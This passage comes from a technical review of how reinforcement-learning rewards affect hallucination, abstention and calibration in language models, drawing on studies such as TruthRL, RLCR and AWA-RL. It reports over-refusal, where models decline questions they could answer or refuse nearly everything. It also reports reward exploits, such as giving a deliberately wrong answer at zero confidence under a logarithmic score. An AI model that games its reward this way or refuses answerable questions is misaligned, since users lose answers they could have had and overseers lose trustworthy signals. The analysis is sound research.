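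Accuracy also counts a failure to answer the same as a false answer. In one example, DeepMath-Zero kept repeating a false quotation from the television series *House of the Dragon* and never gave a final answer. A judge model found this kind of repetition in 17.8% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong responses on SimpleQA, compared with 5.6% for GLM-4-Z1-32B. Part of the lost accuracy may therefore come from models getting stuck repeating themselves.

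Yao and colleagues considered whether training had simply overwritten the models' knowledge, but the size of the weight changes is evidence against this. DeepMath-Zero's weights changed almost 300 times less, on average, than GLM-4-Z1-32B's, yet its TriviaQA score fell 20 points while the GLM model's rose almost 3.

Yao and colleagues also measured calibration. They asked a model each TriviaQA question ten times and used the share of responses that agreed with its most common answer as its confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B and grew from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero. They also trained a classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer would be correct, and report that this worked less well after partial pipelines. But their table of classifier accuracies seems to contain the wrong numbers.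 Nine of the ten are identical to the models' own TriviaQA scores, and one of those is 15.5%, far worse than random guessing on a yes-or-no task.

Hu and colleagues present Li and Ng's study and Yao and colleagues' study as opposite sides of a debate over whether fully trained reasoning models hallucinate more. Both studies include DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and R1 did worse than V3 in Li and Ng's tests but better in Yao and colleagues'. The results can both be right, because a model's accuracy and its number of false answers can rise together. For example, a model could answer 24 of 100 questions correctly, get 40 wrong and decline 36, while a later version gets 28 right and 70 wrong and declines 2.

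### Questions without an answer

Asking questions that have no correct answer avoids this ambiguity, since any definite reply is unsupported. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gathers 20 datasets of such questions, mixed with answerable ones. In one example, a user gives the dose of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, without stating the dog's weight. Other questions rest on false premises or concern events after the model's training. For mathematics and science, the team deleted everything before the final question in ordinary test problems. The main measure is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model declines to give a definite answer. A language model graded the responses, and its grades matched human labels 88% of the time.

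AbstentionBench found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. It measured this on two models: s1.1, which is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B, and a Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Both learned to reason by imitating worked solutions, without reinforcement learning. When a question lacked necessary information, the models often filled it in, even on mathematics problems, where their accuracy on answerable questions had improved.

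Kirichenko and colleagues varied the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Accuracy rose with the limit, while abstention fell on one set of mathematics problems and did not improve on another. They suggest that a badly specified reward may bias models towards confident answers. That can't directly explain s1.1's results, because s1.1 was trained to imitate another model, although it might have learned the bias from that model. The researchers also varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1, with mixed results.

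The study's results for Tülu 3 bear more directly on rewards. The Allen Institute for AI released versions of these models from each stage of training, which were supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DPO trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning stage used mathematics and instructions for which a program can check whether the model complied. Abstention improved over the first two stages for most kinds of question, though not for those with missing context, and then got worse in the last stage. The pattern was the same for the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models.

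This comparison uses the same model before and after reinforcement learning, so distillation and differences between base models can't explain the decline. But the reward may not be the cause, because the last stage also trained the model further on a narrow set of tasks. Separating the two effects would require repeating that stage with the same problems and a different reward.

### Fabricated citations at each training stage

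Naboulsi tested the same Tülu 3 models and a family of OLMo 2 models, and in his results the main increase came much earlier in training. He estimated that, on questions about obscure but real sources, fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones. When he added three more models, the estimated rise was smaller, from 8.1% to 44.8%.

Across all the questions, he found that the odds of fabrication were 10 times those of the base model after supervised fine-tuning and 17 times after DPO. They were still 17 times as high after Tülu 3's last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Most of the increase therefore came before training used any reward, and the verifiable rewards had no measurable further effect.

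The base models' rates are low partly because these models seldom cite anything. Only 5% to 21% of their responses contained a citation, compared with 76% to 84% for the final models. Some of the increase therefore comes from models learning to provide the sources people ask for, which gives them more opportunities to fabricate one.

The effect of the prompt supports the same conclusion. When Naboulsi asked for at least two citations, the estimated fabrication rate of the post-trained models rose from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised it only to about 45%, so length alone can't account for the difference. The request for citations lowered fabrication in the original three base models but raised it from 48% to 72% in a fourth, Qwen2.5-72B. Each of these comparisons changes only the prompt, so it is good evidence about how to question a model but weak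 evidence about what its training rewarded.

Fabrication rose about as steeply for well-known sources as for obscure ones, contrary to Naboulsi's prediction that it would rise most for obscure sources. With fifteen models, the estimated rise was slightly steeper for well-known sources.

For the same Tülu 3 models, the final stage, reinforcement learning, reduced abstention in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests without increasing fabrication in Naboulsi's. Both results are possible because the tests measure different behaviors. Reinforcement learning may have made the models more likely to answer questions that lack necessary information, while they may already have been inventing sources before that stage.

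### Training on mathematics, testing on tools

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained their own models and studied how they use tools, which are functions that a program lets a model call, such as a clock or a weather service. Their benchmark covers 296 tools and has two tests. In the first, the request needs a tool but the model has none. If the model writes a call to an imaginary clock and makes up the time, a judge model counts a hallucination. In the second, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Calling the calculator also counts as a hallucination, though this is closer to a bad decision than to a false statement.

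In one experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that involve no tools. As the model got better at mathematics, it hallucinated more often on both tool tests. Behavior learned from verifiable mathematics can evidently spread to different kinds of tasks, which calculating the expected reward from guessing could not show on its own.

The cause of the spread is less certain because the experiment had no comparison run on the same problems with another reward, or with fine-tuning in place of reinforcement learning. Yin and colleagues did compare the trained model's internal representations with the original model's. On mathematics problems, the similarity stayed above 0.9, where 1 means identical. On tool requests, it fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers. Training on mathematics had thus changed how the model processed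 tool requests, but this doesn't show that the change produced the hallucinations.

A second experiment trained the same model to use tools, once with a chain of thought before each action and once without, keeping the reward, data and settings the same. It then tested two remedies on the version with the chain of thought. The table shows hallucination rates on the two tests and the average reward on the tool tasks (a higher reward is better).

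| Model | No tool | Irrelevant tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without thinking | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to think first | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| Thinking, with a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Thinking, with DPO afterwards | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Both training runs used the same reward, so the reward function alone can't explain the gap between 41.4% and 90.2%. Yin and colleagues attribute the gap to the reasoning step. They may be right, but the model that reasons first also learned the task much better. In all five rows, a higher task reward goes with more hallucination, so the gap could come from how far training had changed the model. Comparing the two runs at the same task reward would help separate these explanations.

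The team ruled out a general loss of instruction-following ability. The model that thinks first dropped only from 62.4 to 59.8 on IFEval, an instruction-following test, and improved from 13.6 to 23.5 on a separate test of multi-turn tool use. They also compared other reasoning models. The distilled Qwen2.5-7B invented missing tools in 74.3% of cases, compared with 34.8% for the ordinary version. Switching on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode raised the rate from 5.1% to 8.8%. Neither comparison tests the effect of a reward, because distillation confounds the first and the second leaves the weights unchanged.

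Yin and colleagues tested two remedies. Instructing the model not to use tools that the prompt doesn't list made almost no difference. They also trained it with DPO on pairs in which the preferred response admitted that a tool was missing, or used the right tool when it was available. This cut hallucinations substantially but also removed almost half of the gain in task reward from training. They call such a loss unavoidable, but two remedies tested on one model are weak evidence for that. Neither remedy changed the reward used during reinforcement learning, the stage at which the problem arose.

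### Training on unanswerable mathematics

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) comes closest to varying the reward. Song, Shi and Zhao trained four models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with Proximal Policy Optimization on about 40,000 competition problems. They instructed the model in every prompt to write "I don't know" in the answer box if it didn't know. A correct answer earned 1 point, while a wrong answer or a refusal earned 0.

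After this standard training, all four models refused unanswerable questions less often. On a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%, and the other three ended at 1% or below. Only the exact phrase in the box counted as a refusal, so a response that explained what was missing and then gave a tentative number counted as an answer.

For a second set of runs, Song and colleagues replaced some training problems with unanswerable ones, which OpenAI's o3-mini made by altering the originals, for example by deleting a condition or making it vague. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. Without the words "starting with 1", the problem has no single answer. The model with standard training assumed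 that the board had held 18 numbers and answered 37, but a board with the numbers from 18 to 52 and the 21 erased would fit just as well. A model trained on the mixed problems found that many combinations were possible and replied that it didn't know.

On the altered problems, a refusal earned 1 point and any other answer earned 0. Using these problems for a tenth of the training data had large effects, as the table shows. Each cell lists the figure from standard training first, then the figure from training with the altered problems.

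| Model | Refusals, unanswerable word problems | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

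Accuracy fell more, by up to 10 points, on the AMC, an American mathematics competition with harder problems than GSM8K. That test has only 40 problems, though Song and colleagues averaged over eight attempts at each. The smallest model hardly learned to refuse until altered problems made up 30% of the data. With half of the data altered, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for the Llama model.

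Each pair of figures comes from two runs with the same starting model, the same algorithm and nearly the same problems, so distillation and differences in base models can't explain the gap between them. The decisive change was that refusals sometimes earned a point. Another run on the same altered problems, with no reward for refusing, would strengthen the evidence for this. The experiment clearly shows that rewarding refusals can restore them. The evidence that the ordinary reward had suppressed them is a little weaker, because the before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the reward from other effects of training only on solvable mathematics.

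The models did well on factual questions even though they had practised refusing only on mathematics. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But every factual question in that test was unanswerable, and all the answerable tests were mathematical, so a model that refused nearly every question outside mathematics would have scored just as well. The training data also contained errors. A manual check found that about 13% of the problems o3-mini had altered were not properly unanswerable, so training sometimes rewarded the models for declining problems they could have solved.

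Both controlled studies measure what a model does when the right response is to decline. They provide much less evidence on whether reinforcement learning makes a model misstate facts it could have got right, such as a birthday or a court ruling. To test whether rewards favour answering over abstaining, Yu and colleagues propose starting several runs from one base model and randomly assigning them different rewards, while keeping the data, training budget, algorithm and tests the same. They would repeat each run with different random seeds and count needless abstentions as well as hallucinations.

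### Deployed models

Companies' early reports on their own models conflicted. DeepSeek reported that R1 had improved on SimpleQA, whereas OpenAI reported in April 2025 that o3 hallucinated more than the older o1. Yao and colleagues began their study to explain that difference.

More recent models differ widely from one another. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 update of a benchmark from a firm that tests AI models, asks hard factual questions about business, health, law, science, the humanities and software. Its hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator:

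hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so a high rate doesn't mean that most of its answers are false. Claude Fable 5.1, at its highest effort setting, has the best accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. That implies it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly and the remaining 10% partly or not at all. Its hallucination rate is therefore 22 ÷ 32, or about 69%, although roughly three of every four complete answers it gave were right.

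Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. These two figures imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. It answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1 but gave less than a quarter as many wrong answers. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model is reliable, because even a model that knows very little can achieve one by declining to answer almost every question it doesn't know the answer to. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis measured the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a non-reasoning model with about a billion parameters. The net score is more informative because it also credits correct answers.

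The leading models have improved quickly. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best of them scored only slightly above 0, meaning they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. The rise to 54 if anything understates the improvement, because the October 2026 version dropped questions that had become too easy. Between those versions, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, while Grok 4.20 with reasoning switched on had the lowest hallucination rate, 17%. A reasoning model can therefore be among the least likely to answer wrongly when it doesn't know the answer. The scores don't show how developers achieved this, because data, model size and rewards all changed from one release to the next.

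## Rewards for admitting uncertainty

Song and colleagues could reward refusals directly because they knew which of their training problems were unanswerable. With ordinary questions, developers know the correct answer but not whether the model can produce it, and giving full points for every "I don't know" would teach the model to always respond that way. Some researchers therefore score abstention between a right and a wrong answer, so that abstaining has a higher expected score than answering only when the model would probably be wrong. Others have the model state its confidence and reward accurate estimates.

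### Giving abstention its own score

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a correct answer 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, as in Anthropic's net score. The table shows what this reward changes under GRPO for a group of four responses containing one correct answer, one abstention and two errors.

| Response | Right-or-wrong reward | Advantage | Three-valued reward | Advantage |
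|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.51 |
| Abstention | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Each error | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |

The right-or-wrong reward discourages the abstention as strongly as the errors. The three-valued rewards average −0.25 (standard deviation 0.829), so the abstention scores slightly above average and becomes slightly more likely.

With two correct answers and one error instead, the average would be +0.25 and the abstention's advantage −0.30. The advantage is positive only when errors outnumber correct answers in the group, so the reward encourages the model to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong and to answer those it usually gets right, without anyone labelling the questions. Wei and colleagues also tried adding labels. They sampled 256 answers to each training question, marked the question as unknown if none was correct, and gave abstentions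 on those questions a full point. This slightly lowered the average net score per hundred questions, from 25.6 to 23.2. They suggest that the labels went out of date as the model changed during training.

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives averages over all four sets, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt.

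| Documents | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Yes | Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Yes | Three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| No | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No | Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| No | Three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

This comparison changes only the reward and keeps the starting model, questions and algorithm the same, which most studies of reinforcement learning and hallucination do not do. The right-or-wrong reward nearly eliminated abstention, both with and without documents. False answers rose by 10 percentage points without documents but fell by 6 with them, because the model learned to answer many more questions correctly. The three-valued reward cut false answers by more than half in both settings, but with documents accuracy rose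 only about half as much as under the right-or-wrong reward, and without documents it did not rise.

The abstentions were mostly appropriate. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained on 84.5% and answered the rest falsely, while the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward got nearly all of them wrong. On GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the model with the three-valued reward abstained on only 2.7% of problems, and its accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%. Wei and colleagues also found improvements on CRAG for other models from 3 to 32 billion parameters. The largest had less room to improve, but its false answers still fell from 27.1% to 18.2%.

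These results depended on the grader. When the team replaced the language model that judged answers with a simple rule, the trained model abstained on almost every question, and its scores imply that it answered none correctly. A rule can mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording. If that happens often enough, answering earns less reward on average than abstaining, even for a model that can answer correctly.

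### How much an abstention should earn

If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention a, then answering pays on average when p − (1 − p) > a. The model should therefore answer when

p > (1 + a)/2

With an abstention reward of −0.5, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the model's chance of being right is above 25%. Raising the abstention reward to +0.5 raises that threshold to 75%.

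Wei and colleagues trained models with a reward of −0.5, 0 or +0.5 for abstaining. As the reward rose, false answers on CRAG with documents fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%, while abstentions rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%. They conclude that 0 is best because it gave the highest net score, 37.2. But the net score also values an abstention at 0, so it favours a model trained with that reward. If an abstention were worth half a point to the user, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher than the one trained with 0, 51.6 to 49.2.

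Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, with different rewards for abstaining. They used MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. The last two columns give the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Abstention reward | Answering pays above | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
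|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The thresholds explain much of this pattern. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at −0.5 guessing scores as well on average as abstaining, and neither model abstained. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite got 47% of the questions right and Qwen 67.5%. At a threshold of 50%, a typical answer from Granite therefore scores worse than abstaining, while one from Qwen scores better, and the two models diverged sharply at that setting. But Granite should not have abstained on every question at +0.3. At a reward of 0 it had answered 21% of the questions and got 71% of those right, which would have been accurate enough to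 make answering them worthwhile at +0.3 too. These figures are rough because the test set had only about 100 questions.

On open-ended mathematics problems, the same method produced no abstentions. Before training, the Granite model abstained on only 0.03% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, when the prompt offered the option. The team sampled eight responses per problem, so at that rate only about one problem in 400 would yield an abstention for the algorithm to reinforce. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, the model was right on 66% of the problems and wrong on the other 34%.

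To make abstentions common enough to reinforce, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on data with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this model got 35% of the MATH problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. The untrained model got 46% right and 54% wrong, so they describe the result as halving the errors while lowering accuracy by about 10 points. The result is much less favourable when compared with plain reinforcement learning, because the extra stage reduced errors by 8 points but correct answers by 31.

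Replacing only the answers to questions the model had got wrong, which should have taught it something about its limits, worked even worse (21% right, 34% wrong). After fine-tuning, the model abstained in about 60% of its responses, and the team believes reinforcement learning could not reverse this.

### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

A bare "I don't know" doesn't help a user who has left something out of the question. For example, a problem might state that cos(arctan x) = x and ask for x² + y without defining y. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to point out such gaps, using the altered mathematics problems that Song and colleagues published. The model's reward depends on whether the problem has an answer.

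| Response | Answerable problem | Unanswerable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" alone, or with the wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know" with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |

A small language model decides whether the explanation matches a reference. The model under training also earns a point for correct formatting.

On a test of about 2,900 questions from several fields, the trained model refused 68.1% of the unanswerable ones, up from 9.4% before any training, and correctly explained the problem in 55.1%, up from 0.6%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, refused 52.2% and correctly explained 46.5%. Much of the improvement in explanations came from an earlier stage of fine-tuning on examples written by DeepSeek-V3, which alone raised correct explanations to 37.0%. Reinforcement learning without the bonus for explaining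 raised them to 50.2%, and the bonus added about five points more.

Liang and colleagues report that these gains did not hurt performance on answerable questions, where accuracy rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. However, their ablation suggests that including unanswerable questions in training limited this improvement. Without them, accuracy reached 67.5% and the model refused only 0.5% of the answerable questions, compared with 57.2% and 20.4% for the full method.

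When the team removed the −1 penalty for refusing an answerable question, the model refused 36.2% of the answerable questions and its accuracy fell to 46.1%, below where it had started. But when an answerable question is too hard for the model, this penalty makes a wild guess earn more reward than "I don't know". Abstain-R1's reward teaches a model to recognise defective questions, whereas TruthRL's also covers sound questions that the model can't answer.

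### Rewarding accurate confidence

An abstention hides whatever the model had worked out, and an ordinary answer hides how likely it is to be wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model give both an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, long used to grade weather forecasts. A correct answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 30% confidence, the figures are 0.51 and −0.09.

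If the answer has a probability p of being right, its expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its average reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. For example, if one candidate answer has an 80% chance of being correct and another has a 30% chance, stating those chances accurately gives an average reward of 0.64 for the first and 0.09 for the second.

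The correctness term is essential because the Brier score alone would give a calibrated model an average reward of −p(1 − p), which is −0.25 at p = 0.5 but 0 at p = 0. The model could then get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues raise this objection to earlier methods that rewarded only calibration.

A logarithmic score can bring the problem back even with the correctness term in place. Suppose the reward is 1 + ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. This also makes q = p the best confidence to state, but the expected reward is then

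p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this comes to −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Under this reward, the deliberately wrong answer scores higher than any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Giving the correctness term more weight narrows this range of probabilities but never eliminates it, because the logarithmic penalty is unbounded. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, likewise states that the Brier score prevents this exploit because it is bounded.

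These results describe the best possible policy, which training may not find. In practice, models trained with RLCR were almost as accurate as models trained with the ordinary reward and much better calibrated on the training task. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B either on mathematics or on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs from the HotpotQA questions so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped into ten bands by confidence.

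| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (HotpotQA test) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (mathematics test) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, ordinary reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
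| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The HotpotQA model trained with the ordinary reward had an error of 0.37 at 63% accuracy and 0.46 at 54% accuracy, the same as if its confidence were 100% for every answer. Its confidence was also no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

RLCR roughly halved the calibration error on unfamiliar tasks, but an error of 0.21 or 0.25 still makes the model's stated confidence unreliable. Damani and colleagues also found that the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradict one another. After HotpotQA training, a separate model trained only to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right did nearly as well as RLCR. Its error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other tasks, but this method requires running two large models.

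The team then tested whether the improvement came from the reward or from prompting the model to reason about its uncertainty. Giving the ordinary model the RLCR prompt lowered its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without that reasoning, so the reward accounts for most of the gain.

### Following a threshold set by the user

A model trained with one abstention reward learns one confidence threshold for answering, which won't suit every user. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first tried the solution that Kalai and colleagues had proposed for tests. They put a random threshold t into each training prompt and set the penalty for errors to match. The model abstained more overall, but its behavior barely responded to the threshold, and it abstained too often even when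 t was 0.

They then dropped the threshold from the prompt and had the model state its confidence q. For a user with threshold t, a simple rule shows the answer if q is at least t and abstains otherwise. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, so answering and abstaining have the same expected reward when the answer's chance of being correct is t. Averaged equally over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward is 2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is exactly RLCR's reward. Rewarding calibrated confidence as RLCR does is therefore equivalent to using this abstention reward with every threshold equally likely.

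Other assumptions about users lead to other rewards. If most users want either a guess, however uncertain, or near certainty, the average reward becomes a logarithmic score. Wu and colleagues clip the model's confidence to just above 0 and just below 1, which bounds the score and avoids giving the model an incentive to make errors deliberately.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition-style problems. Training with the Brier-type reward gave a calibration error of 0.177, compared with 0.560 after training on correctness alone, and slightly higher accuracy (39.5% against 36.1%). Proximal Policy Optimization also trains a second network to predict the reward, and using that prediction as the confidence gave an even lower calibration error of 0.061.

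Calibration carried over to factual questions only in part. Wu and colleagues describe it as a skill that transfers, and on SimpleQA the Brier-trained model's calibration error fell from 0.821 before training to 0.459, which they compare with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451. But their model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so if it was mostly overconfident, its average confidence was roughly 50%. The network that predicts rewards did worse, with an error of 0.665.

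Wu and colleagues also had the model give a confidence for each step of its written solution. The steps were unlabelled, so training used only the final answer, with either the product or the minimum of the step confidences serving as the confidence in the whole response. With the product, a model can give a bad solution a suitably low confidence without marking any step as doubtful. For example, ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%. With the minimum, the model has to give a low confidence to a particular step, and its step confidences were better calibrated (an error of 0.258, against 0.311 with the product).

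Wu and colleagues attributed the failure of the thresholds in the prompt to a noisy training signal. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced it to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group with one abstention and three errors, the rewards are 0, −1, −1, −1 with a penalty of 1, and 0, −9, −9, −9 with a penalty of 9. After the division, both give the abstention +1.73 and each error −0.58, so the model can't learn from this group that errors matter nine times as much to the user in the second case. Only groups that contain correct answers, errors and abstentions preserve the difference, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

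Without the division, the abstention's advantage would be 0.75 in one case and 6.75 in the other. But the penalty t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1, so a few strict prompts could dominate training. He and colleagues therefore multiply all rewards for a prompt by (1 − t)^b, which leaves the break-even point unchanged. They increase b from 0 to 1 during training so that the model first learns to tell the thresholds apart and then trains more stably.

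With these changes, one 4-billion-parameter model learned to follow the threshold. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% on average over eight benchmarks, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. With abstention switched off, its accuracy was 57.4%, close to the 58.2% of a model trained with the ordinary reward.

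The model responds to the target but does not always meet it, as the 81% at a target of 90% shows. It missed by much more on obscure facts. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 38 percentage points, when the targets averaged 45%. RLCR with an external threshold earned a higher overall score at this size, but a lower one with a 30-billion-parameter model.

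### Over-refusal

A model over-refuses when it declines questions it would have answered correctly. Wei and colleagues found an extreme case in a baseline method that fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to questions it can't answer. After fine-tuning on CRAG, the model abstained on 91% of GSM8K math problems, although it had solved 83% of them before the fine-tuning.

A large enough reward for saying "I don't know" can also make a model abstain on most questions. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on grade-school mathematics, giving it one reward for "I don't know", another for a correct answer, and none for a wrong answer. Before this training, about 70% of the model's answers were correct, so answering had a higher average reward than abstaining as long as the reward for abstaining was less than about 70% of the reward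 for a correct answer. In runs below that threshold, the model never ended up answering 20% or fewer of the problems, but it did when the reward for abstaining was high enough.

In Bottman and Oblomkov's analysis, an update on one question also shifts the model's choice on similar questions, so a choice that earns more reward on most of them can spread to the rest. Timing also matters because training may improve the model enough to make answering worthwhile, but only if the model keeps trying to answer. They studied this with logic puzzles in which one verdict always earned a small reward, while the opposite verdict earned a larger one but only with a valid demonstration. At one setting, models trained with this reward from the start gave the verdict that needed a demonstration on as few as 4–15% of the puzzles that called for it, and on at most 47% after 160 steps. Models first trained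 with no reward for the other verdict stayed at 67% or above.

Search agents, which look up documents over several steps before answering, are especially prone to giving up early. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a search agent 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for abstaining. When the agent had no prior training in search, an abstention reward of only 0.05 made it refuse 99.9% of the questions. Without that reward, it learned to answer 49% correctly. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to refusing being much easier than searching. GRPO's normalisation probably made it worse. In a group with one refusal and three failed searches, a reward of 0.05 gives the refusal the same advantage, +1.73, as a full point would. An agent first trained on 5,000 examples of successful searches refused only 24% of the questions, even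 with an abstention reward of 0.2.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning (AWA-RL), sets a separate abstention reward for each question. They first measure how often an agent that never abstains gets the question right, and call this rate p. The reward for abstaining is then

1 − p^γ

where γ, the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1, and p counts as at least 0.05. With γ = 1, answering pays when p is above 50%. With γ = 0.2, it pays above roughly 25%, so a lower γ makes the agent more willing to answer. If the agent refuses more often than the measured rates predict, the method lowers the reward for abstaining during training, and if it refuses less often, the method raises it.

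With γ = 0.2 and prior training in search, the agent abstained on 19% of the questions, and its share of wrong answers fell from about 44% to 28%. Accuracy over all questions dropped only from 55.2% to 52.9%. A fixed reward of 0.2 left a similar share of wrong answers, 27%, but reduced accuracy to 48.8%. Adjusting the reward to each question therefore avoided much of the over-refusal, but required an extra pass through the training data to measure p.

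The measurement can also introduce bias. Language models often know less about minority cultures and topics with little written about them, so training would reward abstaining most on questions about those subjects. Zhang and colleagues warn that people who ask such questions might repeatedly hear that there is not enough information, but they did not test whether this happens.

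## Rewards that check facts in answers and reasoning

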